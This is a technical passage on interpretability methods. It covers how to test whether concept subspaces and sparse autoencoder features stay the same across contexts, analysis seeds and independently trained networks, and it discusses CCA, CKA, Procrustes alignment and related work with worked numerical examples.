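Matching the content means using the same items in both contexts, as Hu and colleagues do with their templates, and balancing anything else that varies, such as length. If the subspaces still differ when each context has ample data, the most likely explanation is that the representation itself has changed. One can also fit a classifier on one context and test it on the other. If a sentiment direction from film reviews also predicts sentiment in news reports, the two contexts share at least part of the code.

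With limited data, sampling error and a real change occur together, but for a single direction it is possible to separate them. Split each set into halves A₁, A₂ and B₁, B₂ of equal size, and estimate the direction in each, with signs chosen consistently. As in a split-half check, the agreement within each set shows how much sampling error shrinks the dot products, so

$$\cos\angle(v_A, v_B) \approx \frac{\hat v_{A_1}\cdot \hat v_{B_1}}{\sqrt{(\hat v_{A_1}\cdot \hat v_{A_2})\,(\hat v_{B_1}\cdot \hat v_{B_2})}} .$$

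If the cosine between halves is 0.8 both within each set and between sets, the ratio is 1 and there is no sign of a difference between contexts. If the cosine between sets is instead 0.6, the ratio is 0.75, which corresponds to an angle of about 41 degrees between the true directions.

The two halves of each prompt set must not share prompts. Suppose overlapping samples raise the agreement within each set from 0.8 to 0.9. If the cosine between sets is 0.8, dividing it by the within-set agreement gives 0.89, which implies an angle of 27 degrees when the true angle is zero. For subspaces with several dimensions, the same comparison is a rough check on how much they overlap, but the individual principal angles are needed to see how many directions have changed.

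Tang and colleagues' study of in-context learning comes close to such a test. They wrote prompts for five relations in three formats (symbolic, question and answer, and ordinary prose) and projected the resulting changes in activation onto a learned subspace. They then scored how well the points clustered, on a scale from −1 to 1. Inside the subspace, the points clustered much more strongly by relation (0.41) than by format (−0.01). Outside it, the scores were 0.02 for relation and 0.17 for format. But the study used the same subspace for all three formats. Estimating it separately from each format and computing the principal angles would test whether the subspace itself stays the same.

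## Refitting the analysis with a different random seed

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from random weights, so two training runs on the same activations give two different dictionaries. If the directions in a dictionary reflect the network rather than the training run, most of them should appear in both. To test this, researchers retrain the SAE on the same network and data with a new seed, so neither the prompts nor sampling error can explain a disagreement. Other methods that search from a random starting point, such as distributed alignment search, can also give different results between seeds, but most of the evidence concerns SAEs.

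### Matching features one by one

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The features of an SAE come in an arbitrary order, so feature 500 in one run need not correspond to feature 500 in the other. They therefore matched features with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder weights, which determine when each feature is active. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

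The two SAEs shared 42% of their features by this rule. With nine seeds, about 35% of one SAE's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs. That share fell slowly with more seeds, and the best-fitting curve leveled off above zero. Training more SAEs may therefore never find every feature.

A feature can have a clear interpretation and still not reappear when the SAE is trained with a different seed. One unmatched feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict quite well where the feature was active. Yet the feature it was paired with in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it.

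Earlier work had reported more consistency across seeds. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) called its training runs robust based on two seeds, and Paulo and Belrose cite previous results of more than 90% shared features in GPT-2. Those SAEs were smaller and used an L1 penalty (the sum of absolute values). In Paulo and Belrose's own experiments, L1 training also increased overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced it. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also compared SAEs from two seeds, on Pythia-70M, and reports an average similarity of 0.376 at the same layer, where identical SAEs would score 1.

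A missing direction could still lie in the span of several directions that the other SAE did find. Comparing the spans of the whole dictionaries can't show whether it does, because 32,768 directions in 768 dimensions almost certainly span the entire space, so any two SAEs of this size would have an overlap of 1. A useful comparison has to select some of the features first.

### How often a feature reappears

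Gerasimov and colleagues selected them by how often they recur. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2's residual stream at layer 7, each with 16,384 features and the same billion tokens in the same order. These were *TopK* SAEs, which keep only the k largest feature activations for each token (here k = 64) and set the rest to zero. For each feature i of one SAE, they searched the other 95 for a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. The *reappearance probability* is the fraction of SAEs that contain one:

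$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{s=1}^{95}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(e_i^{(0)},\, e_j^{(s)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\},$$

where e⁽⁰⁾ᵢ is the feature's direction and e⁽ˢ⁾ⱼ is direction j of SAE s. They call a feature *stable* if this fraction is at least 0.95, which takes a match in 91 of the 95 SAEs, and *unstable* if it is at most 0.05, which allows no more than four. Chance matches are practically impossible, since even the best of 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions would typically reach a cosine of only about 0.14.

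In this setup, 52.2% of the features were stable and 9.8% unstable. The average reappearance probability was about 0.75, so a typical SAE contained a counterpart for about three quarters of another's features. This is much higher than the 42% for Pythia, probably in part because Gerasimov and colleagues didn't require the encoders to agree. The networks and dictionary sizes also differ. Gerasimov and colleagues allowed several features to share a counterpart, but one-to-one matching gave nearly the same set of matched features.

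Unstable features contribute less to the reconstruction. They are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, which takes out about 1.6 times as many activations. Removing the unstable features still degraded the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions much less than removing the stable ones. Automatic descriptions of the two groups also differ. "Substring" appears in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4.1% and 32.0%. For example, an unstable feature may respond to words beginning with "Tro", and a stable one to negations such as "no longer".

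The type of SAE makes a large difference:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
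| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

BatchTopK applies the limit on active features to a whole batch of tokens, HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several limits, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature. The L1 SAE is the most stable but reconstructs worst. JumpReLU with 93 active features explains as much variance as TopK with 80 and has about a third as many unstable features, so greater stability doesn't always mean worse reconstruction.

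When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the number of training tokens from 10 million to 10 billion, the unstable share fell and then levelled off near 8%. The effect of dictionary size depends on the network, so Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger dictionaries agree less is not a general rule. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 features lowered the unstable share from 8.0% to 5.1% at layer 7 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6.2% to 46.8% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

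They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of these SAEs' features were stable over a wide range of cosine thresholds, although many still received high-scoring automatic descriptions. The architecture and the SAE method alone don't produce stability, so the stability in the trained network must come from something GPT-2 learned.

Stable features can also serve as a starting point for a new SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several runs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. Some of its features moved towards less reproducible directions during this training, which suggests these directions help with reconstruction.

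### Several dictionaries for one concept

A feature may fail to reappear because the concept it belongs to has more than one dimension. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue that different runs can divide such a concept in different but equally valid ways. They studied concepts such as temperatures, years and colours, which follow curves and surfaces in Llama 3.1 8B.

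In the simplest case, the data lie on a circle. One SAE might place three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another at 60, 180 and 300. Both can reconstruct every point on the circle exactly with at most two active features. If the data are spread evenly around the circle, the two solutions also have the same training loss, because one is a rotation of the other. Both sets of directions span the same plane, but each direction is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine of 0.5, so no feature passes the 0.7 threshold.

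With four evenly spaced directions, the nearest counterpart is at most 45 degrees away, a cosine of at least 0.707, so every feature passes. A cosine threshold of 0.7 detects this kind of ambiguity in a plane only when an SAE uses few directions or spaces them unevenly. In more dimensions, covering all directions this densely takes many more features.

The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained spread each concept over many overlapping features rather than a compact group. Among the features for years, some responded to the last digit and others to the decade. They found weak agreement between the decoder directions of different types of SAE, but strong agreement between the feature activations on inputs from a single concept. This fits their argument, but the SAEs also differed in architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the seed. Some of the agreement is also unavoidable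 because, as they point out, an SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry, so two good SAEs will both capture the shape of a curve, however they divide it among their features.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs from different seeds on artificial data in 32 dimensions, where they knew the true features. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and another twenty lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. The SAEs recovered the eighty almost perfectly, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared across seeds only about 25% of the time and matched the true directions poorly.

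It's doubtful that different choices of basis within the plane are the whole explanation. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of 45.6 degrees on either side, so each direction covers about a quarter of the circle. If another SAE had m directions in the plane at random angles, a given feature would find a match with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.253)^m .$$

This is 25% for m = 1, 77% for m = 5 and 99.7% for m = 20. If the SAEs had learned twenty well-spread directions within the plane, nearly all of them would have reappeared. Many of the learned directions must therefore have pointed partly out of the plane or bunched together within it. In the appendix, the subspaces from different seeds were clearly more similar than random ones, which is compatible with this imperfect recovery.

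The activations contained enough information to find the individual features. Gerasimov and colleagues took activations h that included exactly one active unstable feature, with direction ĝ, and computed h − ĥ + ĝ, where ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction. If the SAE represents the other features correctly, the result is close to the true feature. Clustering these vectors recovered the twenty directions much better than the SAE had. The procedure requires knowing how many features there are, and retraining the encoder around the corrected directions didn't improve the reconstruction. Still, it suggests that the instability in this test comes from how SAEs learn.

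### Do unstable features span the same subspace?

For GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues measured the dimension of each group with the *effective rank*. If the decoder directions of a group form the columns of a matrix with singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, it is

$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}.$$

If r singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is r. In samples of equal size, the measured effective rank was 0.59 to 0.65 times d for unstable features, depending on the cut-off for instability, and 0.80 to 0.81 times d for stable ones. With d = 768, the unstable features occupy about 450 to 500 effective dimensions. That is fewer than the stable features occupy but still most of the space, whereas the plane in the artificial data took up 2 of 32 dimensions. Effective rank also depends on the number of directions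 in the sample. For 768 random directions in 768 dimensions, it is about 0.8 times d.

To compare seeds, they took the r leading singular directions of the unstable features in SAE a. They then calculated how much of the unstable features in SAE s lies in the span of those directions. With P_a for the projector onto this span and X_s for the matrix of unstable directions in s, the fraction is

$$\mathrm{EV}_{a\to s}(r) = \frac{\lVert P_a X_s\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_s\rVert_F^2}.$$

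They plotted this against the best possible value, which comes from the leading directions of s itself, and concluded that one seed's subspace accurately approximates another's.

The appendix gives no chance baseline for this comparison, although it does give one for the artificial data. As with overlap, a random r-dimensional subspace captures a fraction r/d of X_s on average. At r = 450 that is already 59%. The cross-seed and best-possible curves must also meet at 1 when r = d, so agreement at large r is uninformative. A fairer score would be

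$$\frac{\mathrm{EV}_{a\to s}(r) - r/d}{\mathrm{EV}_{s}(r) - r/d},$$

where EV_s is the best possible value. It is 0 on average for a random subspace and 1 for a perfect match. Suppose that r is half of d and the best possible value is 0.80. A cross-seed value of 0.76 would score 0.87, but a value of 0.55 would score only 0.17.

The subspaces probably do agree more than chance. The low effective rank implies uneven singular values, so the best possible curve should lie well above r/d, and so would any cross-seed curve close to it. A linear classifier provides more direct evidence. Gerasimov and colleagues trained it to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions in one SAE, then applied it to another. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.7 both within a seed and across seeds, whereas labelling every feature unstable would score only about 0.2. Unstable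 features therefore tend to lie in the same part of activation space in every run, although a linear classifier can show this only along one direction.

Even if a subspace recurs more than chance would predict, basis ambiguity may not be the cause. SAE training may well favour the directions along which activations vary most. If two sets of random vectors were drawn from a distribution with the covariance of GPT-2's activations, their leading subspaces would nearly coincide given enough vectors, even if no vector in one set had a counterpart in the other. Unstable features could be noise of this kind or different bases for real multidimensional concepts, and either would produce a shared subspace.

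Two comparisons would help separate them. If the subspace is specific to unstable features, it should capture another seed's unstable features better than a subspace of the same dimension from the stable features or from PCA on the activations. The random GPT-2 is another control. If its SAEs also have unstable features with a reproducible subspace, that subspace doesn't depend on anything the network has learned.

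Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They present basis ambiguity as one concrete mechanism and say their results don't prove that it explains every unstable feature. The sizes of the stable and unstable groups also depend on the two thresholds. They add that pooling features from several runs avoids a trade-off between stability and reconstruction, but this doesn't show that a single run can avoid it.

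### Agreement by construction

A method can pass a seed test simply because it has no seed. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, compared methods for separating the concepts in an image model, DINOv2. DUNE splits a neuron into several subunits. It finds the inputs that activate the neuron most, clusters them by which neurons in the previous layer contributed, and divides the incoming weights among the clusters. The subunits add up exactly to the original neuron. They ran each method three times on the same data, paired the resulting vectors to maximise their similarity, and averaged the cosines:

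| Method | Average cosine between runs | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 1.00 | 84.2% |
| DUNE | 0.92 | 100% |
| Archetypal SAE | 0.87 | 84.8% |
| TopK SAE | 0.81 | 88.6% |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.59 | 89.2% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.13 | 99.97% |
| ReLU SAE with L1 penalty | 0.13 | 47.8% |

PCA has no analysis seed, so its perfect score is not evidence that its components would stay the same if the prompts changed. DUNE has no random initialisation either, but its score is below 1 because its clustering varies between runs.

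DUNE's score isn't directly comparable with those of the SAEs. An SAE vector can end up anywhere in the space, and its counterpart has to be found among thousands of others. DUNE's subunits are paired only with subunits of the same neuron, which share that neuron's incoming weights, so two quite different ways of splitting a neuron may still produce similar vectors. The average cosine between random splits would provide a baseline. However, a penalty lowers DUNE's score when two runs find different numbers of subunits.

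The ranking of the SAEs also conflicts with the results for GPT-2, where L1 training was the most stable and TopK and BatchTopK were practically tied. The L1 SAE in this test explained less than half of the variance, so it was probably a poor fit. Its average cosine of 0.13 is about what you would get by matching thousands of random directions in 768 dimensions. One benchmark is not enough to call a type of SAE unstable, because the training settings and the data also affect stability.

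Fixing the seed of a random method creates a similar illusion. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. An earlier study had used these SAEs to match features between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose warn that the study's positive results probably depend on the shared seed.

### Fine-tuning subspaces

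Researchers compared subspaces across seeds before SAEs became popular. Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft did so in the 2021 paper that introduced LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method for fine-tuning large models with few trainable parameters. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and learns a correction BA, where A has only r rows and B only r columns. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 with r = 64 under two different seeds and compared the leading singular directions of the two A matrices, measuring similarity as overlap divided by the smaller dimension. The runs shared some leading directions, while two random matrices used as a baseline shared none. The runs had more directions in common for the attention modules' query weights than for their value weights.

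This test falls between changing the analysis seed and changing the network seed. The fine-tuned weights differ, but both runs start from the same network, so their subspaces share a coordinate system and can be compared without alignment.

The choice of A matters, because LoRA starts with a random A and with B = 0. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W. The gradients for the two factors are

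$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = GA^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = B^\top G = 0 .$$

The first step of plain gradient descent therefore changes only B, and the correction becomes BA = −ηGAᵀA, where η is the step size. If G = uvᵀ, this equals −ηu(AᵀAv)ᵀ. The output direction u is the same for every seed, but two seeds give nearly perpendicular input directions AᵀAv. The cosine between AᵀAv and v is typically about √(r/d), or 0.07 for r = 64 and GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions.

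Further training can move A towards directions that suit the task, which would explain the overlap in GPT-3, but the model may perform well without this change. *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper by Jiacheng Zhu and colleagues, argues that a random, untrained A should work nearly as well as a trained one. Two runs could then learn the same task with almost unrelated A subspaces, and a researcher would have to compare the B matrices, or the corrections' effects on the same inputs, to see what the runs have in common.

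## Comparing networks trained from different seeds

Two networks with the same architecture but different random seeds often perform about equally well. A researcher may want to know whether they also represent a concept in the same subspace. Principal angles alone aren't enough to determine this, because separately trained networks don't share coordinates. The researcher has to align the coordinates first, and the alignment can itself make the subspaces look more similar.

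### Reordered neurons and rotated streams

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2), \qquad y = h_1 + 2h_2 .$$

A second network has the same neurons in the opposite order, with output weights to match:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1), \qquad y = 2h_1 + h_2 .$$

For the input (1, 1), the hidden activations are (3, 1) in the first network and (1, 3) in the second. Both networks output 5, and their outputs match on every other input too. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and have the same distribution, the neuron that computes 3x₁ has nine times the variance of the other. The leading principal component is therefore (1, 0) in the first network and (0, 1) in the second. The principal angle between them is 90 degrees, the largest possible, even though the networks differ only in how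 their neurons are numbered.

The order of a layer's neurons depends on the network's random starting weights. According to *Interfaces and Modules* (2026), a perceptron with hidden layers of n₁, …, n_L neurons has at least n₁! × … × n_L! equivalent orderings, or about 10⁵⁰⁷ for a single layer of 256 neurons. If k of a layer's d neurons carry a concept and we renumber the layer at random, the subspaces those neurons span before and after overlap by k/d on average, which is chance level. Reordering also makes distances between weights misleading, since *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) points out that reordering GPT-2's attention heads moves the weights far from where they were without changing any prediction. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) therefore matches hidden units by their incoming and outgoing weights before comparing networks from different seeds.

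By the rotation argument, the residual stream has even more freedom. Without normalisation layers, any invertible matrix M would do, because the next layer could undo it. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, work out what normalisation still permits. A common type, RMSNorm, rescales each activation to a fixed length:

$$n(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

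RMSNorm rescales a vector h to a fixed length, giving n(h), then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, which the next linear layer can absorb. A rotation Q doesn't change lengths, so n(Qh) = Q n(h), and the next layer only has to apply the reverse rotation. It can't undo a stretch in the same way. Suppose M doubles the first of two coordinates. The normalised versions of (1, 0) and (0, 1) stay the same, so a linear layer that restores them both has to be the identity. But M turns (1, 1) into (2, 1), which points in a new direction, and the identity can't correct that. Only rotations (with or without a reflection) and uniform scaling can leave the network's output unchanged. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, so adding the same number to all of them doesn't affect its output either.

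Normalisation thus fixes the angles between directions within one such network, but not how the network as a whole is oriented relative to another.

### Using the inputs as coordinates

One remedy is to choose coordinates that both networks share. If both process the same n inputs, each neuron has a list of n activations, one per input, which is a vector in n-dimensional space. The comparison then takes four steps:

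1. Record the activations in two matrices, X for network A and Y for network B, with one row per input and one column per neuron.
2. Subtract each column's mean.
3. Compute orthonormal bases Q_X and Q_Y of the spans of the columns.
4. Take the singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y.

If both spans have dimension k, they are points in Gr(k, n), and the singular values are the cosines of their principal angles. Statisticians call these cosines *canonical correlations*. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of A's neurons and a weighted sum of B's that correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The correlation of two centred vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, so CCA finds the principal vectors of the two spans.

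Suppose A's two neurons have activations (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) on four inputs, and B's have (1, 0, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1, 0). No neuron in A has a correlation above 0.71 in absolute value with a neuron in B. But B's neurons are half the sum and half the difference of A's, so both canonical correlations are 1. Reordering, rotating or stretching either network's activation space wouldn't change this result, because these operations don't change the span of the columns.

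The weakness of this method is that the spans can fill most of the available space. With 1,000 inputs and two unrelated layers of 768 neurons each, both spans lie in 999 dimensions after centring, so their chance overlap is 768/999, or 0.77. Because 768 + 768 exceeds 999 by 537, at least 537 of the 768 canonical correlations are exactly 1. If the number of inputs is no larger than the width of the layers, each span normally fills the whole centred space and every canonical correlation is 1, whatever the networks compute. With 100,000 independent inputs, the chance overlap for the same layers falls to 0.008.

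### From neuron matches to CKA

This kind of comparison predates work on language models. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Yixuan Li, Jason Yosinski and colleagues trained several copies of an image classifier from different random weights and matched neurons by the correlation of their activations. Some neurons had a close counterpart in every network and others had none. They concluded that groups of neurons span low-dimensional subspaces that several networks share, but with different basis vectors. Gerasimov and colleagues later drew a similar conclusion about SAE features from different analysis seeds.

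Liwei Wang and colleagues tested the idea with a stricter definition in 2018. A set of neurons in A and a set in B form a *subspace match* if every neuron's activation vector lies within a small tolerance of the span of the other set. They searched for the largest such sets in the same convolutional layers of networks trained from different initialisations, and found the layers less similar than most people expected. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because a single neuron with an unusual component can prevent an exact match between two spans that are close in most directions.

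Maithra Raghu and colleagues introduced SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) in 2017. It reduces each layer to the principal components that explain, say, 99% of the variance, then applies CCA and averages the canonical correlations. With k = 50 components and 1,000 inputs, the chance overlap is only 0.05. However, the cutoff brings back the problems of choosing k, and a retained direction with almost no variance counts as much as the leading one.

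In 2019 Simon Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure unaffected by invertible linear maps has the trap described above once layers are at least as wide as the number of inputs. They proposed *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which compares the two tables of dot products between inputs. Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations*, describe it as the inner product of the tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ after centring and scaling each to length 1. If XXᵀ has eigenvectors uᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ, and YYᵀ has eigenvectors vⱼ with eigenvalues μⱼ, expanding this inner product gives

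$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(u_i\cdot v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}} .$$

CKA is a weighted sum of squared cosines, with more weight on directions of high variance. If each network has k nonzero eigenvalues and they are all equal, CKA is exactly the overlap between the two subspaces. Kornblith and colleagues tested it on image classifiers that differed only in their initialisation. CKA almost always identified the corresponding layer of the second network, while the CCA measures mostly failed.

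The weighting also means that one strong direction can largely determine the result. Suppose two networks share a direction with variance 100, and each has 50 further directions with variance 1 that are perpendicular to all of the other network's directions. Their CKA is 10,000/10,050, or 0.995, but the overlap is 1/51, or 0.02. CKA's chance level is also above zero. For noise with equal variance in every direction, the standard estimate is about d/(n + d), which is 0.43 for d = 768 neurons and n = 1,000 inputs.

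Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a correction that works for any of these measures. They shuffle the rows of Y, so that the inputs no longer correspond, and recompute the score 200 times. If τ is approximately the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores, the corrected score is

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

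Rescaling an overlap of 0.80 against a shuffled baseline of τ = 0.77 gives (0.80 − 0.77)/(1 − 0.77) = 0.13. Many studies compare all pairs of layers and report the highest score, which favours deeper networks because they have more pairs to search. When a study does this, it has to run the same search over layer pairs on each shuffle.

Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, uncorrected CKA rose with the performance of the language model (a correlation of 0.86), which other researchers had taken as evidence that better models converge. The correction reduced this correlation to 0.45. For a measure of whether two models agree on each input's ten nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed at about 0.85 after correction. These models differ in much more than their seeds, but the inflation comes from the ratio of width to number of inputs, so it would affect a comparison of seeds too.

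### Fitting a rotation

The other remedy keeps the activation spaces and rotates one onto the other. This is the *orthogonal Procrustes* problem. As *Geometric Stability* (2026) sets out the steps, we centre X and Y, divide each by its Frobenius norm, and compute the SVD

$$Y^\top X = U\Sigma V^\top, \qquad R = UV^\top .$$

This R brings YR as close to X as any rotation or reflection can. If the columns of A and B are orthonormal bases for the subspaces of networks A and B, then the columns of RᵀB span network B's subspace in network A's coordinates, and the singular values of AᵀRᵀB are the cosines of the principal angles. The researcher should fit R on one set of inputs and estimate the subspaces on another. Fitting R to A and B themselves would be pointless, because any k-dimensional subspace can be rotated exactly onto any other.

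Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, put Procrustes into a larger family. Their distance is the smallest difference that remains after the best alignment,

$$d(X, Y) = \min_{T\in\mathcal G}\lVert X - YT\rVert ,$$

where 𝒢 is the set of permitted alignments. They prove that this is a proper metric if 𝒢 is a group of rotations and reflections, of which reorderings are a special case. Layers of different widths first need the same number of columns, for which one can use PCA or add columns of zeros. CCA belongs to the family as well. If one first rescales the activations to have equal variance in all directions and then fits a rotation, the resulting angle is the arccosine of the average canonical correlation.

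| Permitted alignment | What perfect agreement means | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering | Every neuron has an exact counterpart | The numbering of neurons |
| Rotation or reflection | All distances and angles between inputs are equal | Which neurons carry the information |
| Any invertible linear map | A linear readout can extract the same information | How strongly each direction varies |

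Aligning two networks with a rotation instead of a general linear map sometimes loses surprisingly little accuracy. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Adrián Csiszárik and colleagues in which a rotation aligned the later layers of differently initialised convolutional networks as accurately as a general linear map. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models trained separately on single languages. Searching one model's activations for the counterpart of an activation in the other succeeded 0.2% of the time without alignment and 88.7% of the time after one rotation. Two more flexible maps, a linear map with an offset and a small neural network, had lower reconstruction error than the rotation but found the right counterpart less often.

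A rotation is still flexible enough to fit noise. When it is fitted to unrelated, normally distributed activations of width 768, the average cosine is about 0.24 on the 10,000 inputs used for fitting and zero on new inputs. Williams and colleagues found that the Procrustes distance between two convolutional layers was still rising at 10,000 images, so the layers would have looked more alike with fewer images.

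Testing on held-out inputs doesn't remove every false agreement between subspaces. Suppose each network has one direction with variance 100 and one with variance 1, and their responses to the inputs are unrelated. The entries of YᵀX are then due to chance, but the largest usually pairs the two strong directions, so the rotation R tends to turn one onto the other. These directions are also the leading principal components on new inputs, so the overlap at k = 1 is close to 1 there too. The same thing can happen in wider layers if a few directions hold most of the variance. Fitting a rotation on shuffled pairs reveals the problem, because the overlap stays nearly the same. One can also check whether the held-out activations agree input by input within the aligned subspace, since those of unrelated networks would not.

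### Language models from several seeds

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the main public resource for such comparisons. It adds nine newly trained versions of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for ten seeds per size including the originals. The seeds change both the starting weights and the way documents are combined into training sequences.

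Accuracy was similar across seeds, apart from two runs of the largest model whose loss had spiked during training. On two multiple-choice tests, agreement between seeds' answers settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so two seeds can get similar scores while choosing different answers to many questions. Van der Wal and colleagues also report subspace angles between linear probes, which fall to about 20 degrees late in training. These angles compare consecutive checkpoints of a single run, where the coordinates carry over, and don't measure the angle between seeds.

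*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), an independent preprint, directly compared nine of the 70-million-parameter models. In all but the early layers, an SAE trained on one seed's residual stream reconstructed another seed's stream worse than a constant would. After a single Procrustes rotation, the same SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance. The rotations looked random, and they were no closer to a reordering of neurons than random rotations are. A random rotation has a trace close to zero, so with d = 512, the formula ‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R) gives an expected distance from the identity of √1,024 = 32. The measured rotations averaged 31.99.

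Good reconstruction after rotation is weaker evidence of shared features than it seems. In a smaller model that McCann trained on sequences of brackets, rotation brought the explained variance to 0.976–0.990, but random noise with matching mean and covariance reached 0.94–0.98. An SAE can apparently reconstruct almost any data whose covariance resembles that of its training data. A better test is whether SAE features are active on the same inputs in both networks. In Pythia, the average correlation rose from 0.01–0.08 before rotation to 0.25–0.44 afterward, depending on the layer. This is clear evidence of a shared arrangement, but also of large differences that rotation doesn't remove.

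One of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with the rest. When decoder directions from SAEs trained on different seeds were matched without any alignment, the best matches had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. If the streams are randomly rotated relative to each other, the decoder directions should be too, and the best match among 4,096 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.16. Starting all SAEs from the same random weights could produce such a close match, as Paulo and Belrose suspected in Gemma Scope, but this is only a guess.

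Murphy and Brostow compared models from different families, which is a harder test than changing the seed. For each word, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words, then added the rotated directions for 300 held-out words to the second model's activations. At middle depth, the side effects on other words had a rank correlation of 0.78 with those of the second model's own directions. The best linear map reached 0.85, and a rotation fitted on shuffled words scored zero or less.

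A version of CKA that corrects for chance averaged 0.78 across families in late layers, and 0.002 with shuffled words. Replacing all the trained layers with random ones, while keeping the trained output vectors for words, still gave 0.57. Much of the agreement therefore comes from similar output vocabularies. Shuffling the words can't show this because it destroys every kind of correspondence at once.

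### Shared subspaces of weights

Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) report in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* that the weights of networks with the same architecture converge to a shared low-dimensional subspace at each layer, "regardless of initialization, task, or domain". They stack the weights of many models, subtract a mean, and use an SVD to find the directions that explain most of the variance. Their collections include about 500 vision transformers, 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B and 50 versions of LLaMA3-8B.

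In a test of the subspace, projecting the weights of five more vision transformers onto 16 dimensions lowered accuracy only from 91.3% to 87.8%. For the LoRA corrections, the directions left out of the subspace worked much worse than those in it.

Most of this evidence doesn't come from networks trained from different seeds. All the LoRA corrections are for one base model, and the LLaMA models are fine-tuned versions of another. A commenter in lukeplato's Hacker News thread *The universal weight subspace hypothesis* (2025) objects that the 500 vision transformers are also fine-tuned from a single base model. The source is informal, and Kaushik and colleagues describe those models as having different initialisations. If the objection is right, each network is the same base weights plus a small change, so one would expect the networks to share a subspace.

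The relevant test used nine ResNet-50 image classifiers, trained from scratch on different data sets. Reconstructing the networks from the shared subspace gave an average accuracy of 77.9% on out-of-distribution tasks, compared with 81.0% for the original networks. Kaushik and colleagues regard the result as significant because this collection scored very low on the measure they use to judge whether a collection is suitable.

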